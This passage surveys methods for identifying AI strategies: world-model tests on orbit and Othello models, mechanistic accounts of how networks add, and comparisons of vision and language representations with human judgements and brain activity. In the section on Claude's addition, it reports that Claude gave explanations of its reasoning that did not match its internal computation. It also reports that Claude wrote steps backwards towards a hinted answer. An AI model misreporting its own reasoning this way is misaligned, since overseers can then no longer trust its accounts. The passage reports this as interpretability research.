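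GPT-4 was far less accurate at counting 29 letters than 30, which also fits this account. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that systems trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all, and they do not conclude that language models are simply poor at such tasks.

People should take the same test before anyone concludes that the effect isn't humanlike, because people also tend to reason better about plausible content and may guess the last few words when decoding a familiar sentence.

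Reasoning models receive further training that rewards correct answers, and they can work through a code letter by letter. If errors depend on the training goal, this training should weaken the effect. When McCoy and colleagues later tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of familiar tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. This supports the general approach, though measuring the size of the effect in current models would require a new test.

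### A model that predicts orbits

Sometimes two strategies agree on every ordinary item, and researchers need a different task to tell them apart. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton could make the same prediction from the force between the planet and the sun, and his law also answers questions about other things than orbits:

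force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) / distance²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a new task. They gave it a small share of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest.

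This test is based on the idea that a few examples never determine a rule on their own. A learner has to fill in the rest from its existing assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should need only a few forces to infer the others, but this model predicted them poorly.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a learner that received the true masses, positions and speeds, they recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the transformer relied on rules of thumb that applied only to particular tasks.

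Vafa and colleagues found something similar with models trained on the board game Othello. The models' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. When a model was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but its board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but less about the rest of the board.

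### Does fine-tuning change what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning may erase the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer's weights unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, these estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuned model had also lost much of its information about speed and distance.

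They blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which the sun always had the same mass. This criticism applies most clearly to the experiment on our own solar system. They also found the opposite error with a model of exploding stars that had failed to learn its original task. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity contained little information about energy. After fine-tuning, it predicted energy fairly well, because it had learned to do so during the test.

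However, a correlation of 0.91 shows only that the model contains information about the force, and it may not use that information to predict orbits. Force is also related to the shape of an orbit, so a model that fits ellipses could contain much of the same information.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this possibility. It first identifies a problem with the original model's input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The model had no information at the start about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. The model learned only a rough map of space, which makes it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

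Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates, adding some noise to make the models' predictions more stable. They varied how many earlier positions the model could use and measured how well its internal activity predicted the force and the ellipse's shape.

| Earlier positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

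The model seems to have learned something like Newton's method when it saw two past positions, and something like Kepler's when it saw 100. The model that saw 100 predicted orbits better because it could average out the noise. Liu and colleagues changed how many positions the model saw and found that the result changed too, which is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of two finished models. But they used a simpler version of the orbit task, so their experiment does not prove that the original model fitted ellipses.

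A sudden push to the planet would be a good diagnostic item. A model that fits one ellipse to all earlier positions would combine the old orbit with the new one and make a predictable error, while one that uses only the last two positions would recover as soon as both came after the push. This test needs no fine-tuning, so it could not overwrite what the model had learned.

### When diagnostic items mislead

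Researchers often have to create unusual items to separate two strategies, and these may be too strange for anyone to solve. Many of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture were hard for people as well as networks. Mondorf and colleagues also found that 6.2% of the puzzles they first generated were faulty, with an inconsistent rule or examples that allowed more than one answer, and they corrected these before testing. Researchers should try new items on people first and include ordinary items that look equally unfamiliar. If a learner fails on those too, researchers can infer little about its strategy from its failure on the diagnostic items.

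A third strategy, always choosing the second number from the left, gives the same answers as the middle rule on all three rows in the first table. On the row 3 8 1 6 9, however, the middle rule gives 1, the second-from-the-left rule gives 8, and Claude's rule gives 3. Researchers can rarely rule out every alternative, but each new item of this kind lets them eliminate some.

A sound result for one model may not apply to the next. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites an early test in which GPT-4 solved 25% of ConceptARC and people solved 91%. Two years later, o3 scored about the same as people on their first attempts. Researchers should therefore name the exact model and settings they tested and repeat the test when either changes.

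Reusing test items is risky because newer models may have trained on them. ConceptARC, for example, has been public since 2023. A developer can also train a model to give the human answers on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, without changing how it handles other pictures. Generating new items while keeping each strategy's predictions the same makes it harder for a model to pass by having seen the test.

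## Finding the mechanism inside the network: addition as a case

Test items can rule out strategies, but researchers can also try to work out a network's procedure from its weights and internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Addition is a good first case because there are several known ways to add two numbers, and psychologists have studied which ones people use.

### Reading activity and changing it

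Researchers begin by recording the activity of a network's units while it solves many problems. They then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something, such as the last digit of the answer, from that activity. As with the force in the orbit model, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

Researchers therefore also change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin", and its activity included a pattern that stood for Texas. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This shows that the model was using the state to find the capital, because the swap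 should have made no difference if it had memorised one answer to the whole question.

In activation patching, researchers can run a network on 36 + 59 and on 21 + 59, then copy the activity of one part from the first run into the second. If that part carries the first number, the answer should move from 80 towards 95. In an ablation, they switch the part off by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many problems.

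Removing a large enough part of any network will damage its performance, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. If the part handles certain problems, ablating it should do the most harm on those problems, and ablating the same number of other units should do less harm. Researchers can also ablate everything except the proposed mechanism to see whether it is enough to produce the answers.

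### How people add

A person can work out 36 + 59 in several ways:

- Carrying: 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
- Decomposition: 36 + 60 = 96, minus 1.
- Counting: start at 59 and count up 36.
- Recall: remember the answer, which is more likely for a small sum such as 6 + 9.

Young children use several methods to add small numbers. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Siegler asked children of about five to eight how they had solved each sum. They had counted up from the larger number on a little over a third of the sums. On the rest, they remembered the answer, broke the sum into easier ones, counted from one or guessed. Psychologists had previously thought that young children mainly count up from the larger number, a method that predicts longer solution times when the smaller number is larger. Children's average times do follow this pattern, but Siegler showed that the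 average was misleading.

The solution times supported the children's reports. Times followed the smaller number closely on sums where children said they had counted up from the larger one, but much less closely on other sums. The same child also used different methods for different sums, and sometimes for the same sum on different days.

Siegler and Eric Jenkins later followed four- and five-year-olds over several weeks of practice. Most of the children discovered how to count up from the larger number but kept using their older methods too. Sums such as 2 + 21, which take a long time to solve by counting from one, encouraged them to use the new method more. Children therefore change how often they use each method, instead of simply replacing one with another.

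### Adding on a clock

The best-understood mechanism for addition comes from networks that add numbers on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 7 at 210°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small transformer trained on a clock with 113 numbers. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles, A and B, it combines these coordinates:

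cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 240° and 210°, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is 3 on the clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. On the 12-hour clock, 3 would score 1, its neighbour 4 would score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, would score −1.

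With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles with different step sizes. Moving to the next number covers 14/113 of a turn (about 45°) on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

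Nanda and colleagues first found regular waves in the network's weights and activity, which they treated only as suggestive evidence. They then removed each circle's contribution from the output in turn, and every removal raised the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the directions of activity through which the five circles reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 (ln 113) from guessing equally among the 113 answers.

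The network's representation of the numbers also contained a sixth circle, which later parts of the network hardly used. Someone who looked only at the network's activity might have included this circle in the mechanism.

The same tests help to explain grokking. Across the network's checkpoints, the clock method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while performance on new sums stayed flat. Performance jumped later, as the network lost the weights that produced its memorised answers. A sudden improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the learner has just found a new method.

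### The pizza method

Finding that a network represents numbers on a circle is not enough to identify how it adds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Both arranged the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but only one used the clock method.

The other network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 225°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, which is again the position of 3. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method, because the midpoints for each answer fall into slices of the circle.

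The two methods require different operations. The clock method multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that decides how much information to take from each token. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily. It doubles an angle t by using an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

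At 225°, both sides are 0. The trained networks used more complicated versions of this calculation.

The pizza method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. For example, 9 + 3 should give 12 and 10 + 4 should give 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

The two methods can give the same right answer with different levels of confidence. The sums 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 both lead to 3 on the clock, and the clock method should score that answer equally highly for both sums. The pizza method multiplies the score by the length of the line from the centre to the midpoint. That length is 0.97 for 8 and 7, which are 30° apart, but only 0.26 for 10 and 5, which are 150° apart.

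Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in one network's scores for possible answers, and the clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, this network's accuracy fell to zero for numbers at certain distances from each other, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

### How a network covers the gap

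A network can make up for the gap by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Two of the circles in the pizza network had steps of 3/59 and 17/59 of a turn. Numbers that differ by 10 are 183° apart on the first circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre. On the second, they are 43° apart, and their midpoint is 93% of the way from the centre to the edge.

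The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. It also had three additional circles, each of which made up for a weak spot in one of the first three by placing numbers that were nearly opposite on the original circle close together. With all six circles, the network solved every sum. But the additional circles contributed little to the final answers, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that they were left over from an earlier stage of training.

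A network's design partly determines which method it learns. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed version that treats all tokens equally. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza method, and those with mostly normal attention the clock method. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the clock method, probably because their ordinary layers could do more. Some networks may use the clock method on one circle and the pizza method on another.

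Other networks used neither method. In these experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers arranged numbers on circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The results show that networks can solve even this simple task in many ways. They don't show how common the methods are in ordinary transformers, because Zhong and colleagues had varied the attention artificially.

The clock method also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same use of circles in a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time. Changing the corresponding weights confirmed that the network needed them to add accurately.

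### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around. But the last digit of a sum returns to 0 after 9, so clock arithmetic can supply that part of the answer.

When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. If the first path places the answer between 88 and 97 and the second determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

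By contrast, a person who carries the 1 works out each digit in turn, from right to left, without estimating the total. The two methods can also go wrong in different ways. Someone who forgets the carried 1 will answer 85. If Claude's estimate is wrong but its last digit is right, it could answer either 85 or 105.

When asked how it found the answer, Claude described the carrying method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people but had to develop its own way of calculating. If so, its explanation correctly describes how people are taught to add, but not what happened inside the model.

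Researchers can check a model's account of its method by inspecting its internal activity, much as Siegler's study used solution times to check what children said about their methods. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, and its activity contained the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. Claude also claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the suggested answer.

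A model that writes out column addition before answering is a different case, because the written digits can help it calculate the rest. Researchers should still test whether changing a written step changes the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many simple rules in four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, which they call a "bag of heuristics". For example, one unit responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to even numbers or to particular last digits.

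For 226 − 68, the first rule favours every number from 150 to 180. A rule for the last digit would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, favouring results between 140 and 165, would leave only 158, so the three rules together give the right answer although none does alone.

Nikankin and colleagues first used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. They then replaced the activity of all other parts with averages and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

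faithfulness = (score with the selected parts − score with no parts) / (score of the full model − score with no parts)

Faithfulness, a score based on how strongly the model favours the right answer, averaged 0.96 for the selected parts across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the layers that produce the answer, about 1.5% of the units were enough to keep performance high, and 91% of these matched a rule the researchers could recognise.

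With all units active, the model's accuracy was about 95%. Switching off the units for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. An ablation should produce this kind of specific effect. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model made mistakes because fewer rules applied to a problem or because the rules together gave the right answer less support. More rules applied on average to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

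In Pythia, a model with public checkpoints, the rules developed gradually. They already accounted for most of its arithmetic ability at the earliest checkpoint the researchers studied, so there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Children switch between methods that they can use separately, whereas language models seem to apply many rules to the same sum at once.

### Numbers on a helix

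Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, but described the mechanism differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that language models represent a number on a straight line and several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Combining a circle with a line produces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

Each circle gives different information about 36 + 59, if the model adds angles as on a clock.

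| Circle repeats after | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, without full turns | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

The last circle could give the exact answer on its own, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the answer. The other circles separate neighbouring numbers much more clearly.

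To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activity for one number with the values the helix predicts. This had about 86% of the effect of copying the full activity, compared with 37% for a curve without circles. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no effect on the answers. Removing the helix from the model's activity hurt addition about as much as removing all the activity for that number.

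They also traced the order of the steps. In the middle layers of GPT-J, a few parts copy the two numbers to the place where the answer will appear. The next layers build the helix for the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer.

It is still unclear how the models get from two helices to one. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect the model to use the same trigonometric formulas as Nanda's small network, but they could not isolate this calculation. So their evidence is strong for how the models represent numbers but weaker for the claim that they add with the clock method. On some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix also worked less well than a general statistical summary of the activity.

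### Do these accounts conflict?

The accounts agree more than their titles suggest. A unit that takes input from the circle of ten can respond to all answers ending in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. The circle of 100 can supply the rough size of the answer that Anthropic found, while the circle of ten supplies the last digit. One study describes how the models represent numbers, Nikankin and colleagues' describes how single units respond, and Anthropic's describes how information flows through the model.

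Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the two numbers with one systematic method, the clock, while Nikankin and colleagues think that many separate rules together produce the answer. The models' mistakes fit either view. GPT-J solved only 80.5% of sums with numbers below 100, which could mean that some rules work poorly or that the clock method is noisy. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock could be one of several methods in the same model.

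Researchers would have to trace the whole combining step to settle the question. If they found units that jointly carry out the trigonometric formulas for all pairs of numbers, the clock account would be right. If the units worked only for limited groups of sums and shared no formula, the heuristics account would fit better. The network might also use a mixture of methods, as the children Siegler studied did, and averaging over many sums could hide this.

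### Longer numbers and newer models

All these accounts cover short sums in models from 2024 or earlier. No comparable account seems to exist for how the leading models of 2026 add, but more recent studies show how models behave with longer numbers, where a general method such as carrying has the greatest advantage.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that frontier models became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one of the numbers were written in the wrong columns. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 when two digits add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10.

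Errors in borderline carry decisions seem to occur independently. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n right in a sum is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 3% error rate and ten borderline decisions, this is about 74%.

People also misalign columns and forget to carry. But a person who forgets should do so about as often when two digits add up to 17 as when they add up to 10. We would expect errors near 10, the boundary for carrying, from a model that estimates whether the total is large enough to carry. This explanation is only inferred from the errors and would need to be tested inside the models. The misalignment errors often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers grew longer, possibly because some models combine several digits into one token.

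The order of writing is another problem. People who add in columns start on the right, but a model that answers immediately has to write the leftmost digit first. That digit depends on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1,000. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard way of writing sums therefore suits language models badly.

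Despite these difficulties, a transformer can add exactly. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, which read numbers one digit at a time. Before the change, the larger model solved at most 2% of sums with 17 or more digits. Afterwards, both models solved all test sums with up to 30 digits in all ten sessions, though the agent had practised only on sums of up to 12 digits. When the larger model was trained on the same practice material, its accuracy still fell as the sums got longer. The models therefore failed to add long numbers because of what they had learned, not because of a limit in their design.

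### What simplified accounts leave out

Lampinen warns that a simplified account of a network may hold only for the inputs that researchers used to develop it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp change at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so their helix account of two-digit numbers may not apply to three-digit ones. Nikankin and colleagues likewise note that their results may not carry over to models that read each digit separately. This problem is much smaller for Nanda's network, because there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and the researchers could check them all.

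Researchers can also overlook weak signals, because many methods of analysis are based on the assumption that the strongest signals matter most. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Lampinen describes networks that represented simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both were equally important for the task. The same assumption can lead researchers to overrate strong signals, such as the pizza network's additional circles, which were easy to see but contributed little.

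The accounts of language models are also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the method rather than the model. A person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Does mechanistic interpretability ask for too much?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem comes from the complexity of large models, not just from unfinished work. It compares them to the weather, since meteorologists don't predict storms by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out almost everything, probably including rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

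The article also criticises the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The units they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into understandable parts, after the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

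The argument about size applies more to explaining a whole model than to explaining one ability, because a huge model can contain a small procedure. Nanda and colleagues gave a short and nearly complete account of how their network does addition. They acknowledge that this took a great deal of manual work on a small network with a single task, and that larger models would require automated methods. Anthropic hopes that AI systems can help with this.

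A partial account can also be useful if it predicts the result of an intervention. The researchers who swapped Texas for California did not need to understand the rest of Claude to show that it was using the state to find the capital. A researcher who wants to know whether a model carries the 1 only needs to distinguish carrying from the alternatives. But a partial account can't guarantee how the model will behave in untested cases, so this argument does not resolve the safety concern raised in the article.

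Addition is a nearly ideal case for the method because the task is simple and we know what a correct procedure looks like. Researchers still disagree, though, about how language models add two numbers below 100. This disagreement supports the article's case for doubting that more complex abilities can be fully explained, but not its claim that the returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent".

The article recommends studying patterns of activity across many units instead of individual units and connections. Its author has worked on this approach, which can also be used to change a model's behaviour. The two approaches overlap in practice. The helix is a pattern across many units, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had to find it before they could trace which parts of the model build the answer.

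## Comparing internal representations with human judgements and brain activity

For most abilities, nobody can yet trace a large network's procedure step by step, but researchers can test whether the network organises its inputs as people do. When a network processes a picture, each unit reaches some level of activity, and the list of these levels is the network's representation of the picture. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of items as similar or different. Researchers can measure it without knowing which unit in one system corresponds to which unit or brain cell in the other.

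### Choosing the odd one out

In one common procedure, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. To get the network's choice, researchers calculate how similar the lists are for each pair of pictures, usually by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair.

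In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give an example where the task is to pick the odd one out from pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

| | Furry mammal | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | 2 |
| Starfish | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |

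The similarity of the fox and the starfish is 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The similarity is 1 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the starfish and the cat. The network therefore picks the cat, although it has the information to pick the starfish. If researchers divide the background numbers by 4, the similarity of the fox and the starfish falls to 0.25, and the network picks the starfish.

A network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which it picks the same odd one out as people. Guessing gives 33%. Because people often disagree with each other, the ceiling is only about 67% for THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

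### Correlating two tables

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, uses more of the information in the representations. Researchers make a table for each system of how different each pair of items is, then correlate the two tables. For brain recordings, the difference is often 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns for two items. Here are invented numbers for four items, which form six pairs.

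| Pair | Difference in brain | Rank | Difference in network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, horse | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Car, bus | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Horse, bus | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Horse, car | 0.75 | 4 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Dog, car | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Dog, bus | 0.90 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 |

Researchers often compare the ranks, because the two scales may differ. With n pairs, the rank correlation is:

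ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four pairs differ by one rank and two don't differ, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. A high correlation can come from one coarse distinction. A network that only separated animals from vehicles, and treated all animals alike and all vehicles alike, would still reach about 0.83 after a correction for ties.

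Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, advise researchers to include control models, because even raw pixels or a network with random weights can explain a small but significant part of the activity in the brain's sensory regions. Researchers also have to decide which layer of a network to compare. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that convolutional networks matched people's behaviour best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on pictures with text matched it best in their middle layers. Comparing only final layers would therefore underrate the transformers.

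### Predicting how people learn from pictures

People rarely judge similarity and mostly use their knowledge of objects for other things. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether the representations of 86 pretrained networks could predict how people learn.

In one task, 91 people delivered each picture to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes, then found out whether they had chosen the right dinosaur. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures and saw how many points each was worth. The right answer depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related a picture was, but participants had to discover this themselves. No picture appeared twice, so they could not succeed by memorising.

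For every trial, Demircan and colleagues trained a simple program on a network's representations of the earlier pictures and their correct answers. The program learned a weight for each number in the representation and used the weights to judge the next picture. The researchers then measured how well these judgements predicted the participant's choice:

R² = 1 − (model's negative log likelihood / negative log likelihood of guessing)

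A model that scores 0.52 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing, has an R² of about 0.25.

All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP networks, which learn from captioned pictures, took the top seven places for the dinosaur task and the top six for the points task. Fourteen of them predicted the dinosaur choices better than the features the researchers had used to build the task. This is possible because predicting people's choices includes predicting their mistakes, and CLIP networks made some of the same mistakes.

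CLIP networks were also trained on the most pictures, between 400 million and 2 billion, and networks trained on more pictures generally predicted people better (correlation 0.52). To separate the two explanations, Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained on the same 15 million pictures. Those trained with captions still predicted people better than those that only learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture. But captions may add information, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training method or the extra information made the difference.

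### Why adjusted networks did no better

Demircan and colleagues also tested three sets of networks that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like. DreamSim and gLocal used human similarity judgements, while Harmonization trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. None of the three methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. However, Harmonization and gLocal raised the networks' average accuracy on the tasks.

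The study found that different measures of alignment often disagree, though it does not establish why. A network's success at predicting learning correlated at 0.54 with its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, which uses the same pictures. It correlated at 0.35 with another set of similarity judgements, and did not correlate with a test of fine visual differences. It correlated at −0.48 with a measure of whether networks use the same parts of a picture as people. Making a network more human-like on one of these measures therefore need not help with the others.

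The tasks may be another reason. An overall similarity judgement mixes many features, whereas these learners had to find one feature and ignore the rest. The simple program could already learn to give the background little weight, so an adjustment that does this in advance may have added little.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

In a later study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Nature, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained the networks much more extensively. They first looked for the kinds of comparison on which vision models differ from people. They collected new odd-one-out judgements on three kinds of triplet: pictures from broadly different categories, pictures from a single category, and two pictures from one category with a third from another.

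| Pictures in the triplet | Models before | Models after retraining | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the models were often good at telling categories apart but poor at relating them to each other. One classifier represented lizards similarly to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. The weakest model was barely better than guessing on broadly different categories.

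The THINGS collection contains too few pictures to retrain a large model directly, because the model would overfit and lose other skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took a strong vision model, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small added layer on the THINGS choices. Like dividing the background numbers by 4, this layer changes how much each feature counts. The result served as a teacher.
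2. They had the teacher judge 10 million triplets drawn from more than a million ImageNet photographs. They grouped the photographs by similarity first and usually drew two from one group and one from another.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The models learned the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. A model can turn similarities into probabilities with this formula:

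P(pair is most similar) = e^(similarity of that pair) / (sum of e^similarity over all three pairs)

The adjusted numbers for the fox, the starfish and the cat give similarities of 0.25, 1 and 0. The probability that the starfish is the odd one out is then e¹ / (e^0.25 + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 54%, so the training example also records that the choice was close.

After retraining, the models tended to be more uncertain about the choices that took people longer. For broadly different categories, the correlation was about 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 before. The retrained models also agreed with people on these triplets more than people agreed with one another, which is possible because the researchers compared the models with the majority's choice.

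The retraining also helped with tasks that don't involve similarity judgements. When models learned each category from one labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as other breeds of the same animal. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

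Some of this improvement could have come from the teacher's own knowledge, since it was a strong vision model before it saw any human judgements. But the human data also seems to have mattered, because when a retrained model disagreed with a comparison model that lacked the human adjustment, every participant sided more often with the retrained one. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their models ignore context, that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that copying people's flaws would not be an improvement.

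These results don't contradict those of Demircan and colleagues, who tested earlier methods and measured something different. Human similarity judgements can help a network solve a task without helping it predict which mistakes people will make while solving it.

### Who did what to whom

With language, as with pictures, a match over many items can hide a mismatch on the ones that matter. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people's brains as they read 108 sentences. Some pairs of sentences described different events in nearly the same words, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

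Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every kind of model the researchers tested matched activity in the brain's language regions to some extent, including one that only averaged the meanings of the words. Most pairs have few words in common, so word meanings are enough to tell the two sentences apart. The results changed when the researchers looked only at the 918 pairs with similar vocabulary.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
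|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The model in the last row compares two sentences role by role, such as who acts and what they act on. A negative correlation means that sentence pairs a model treated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not represent sentence structure the way the brain does.

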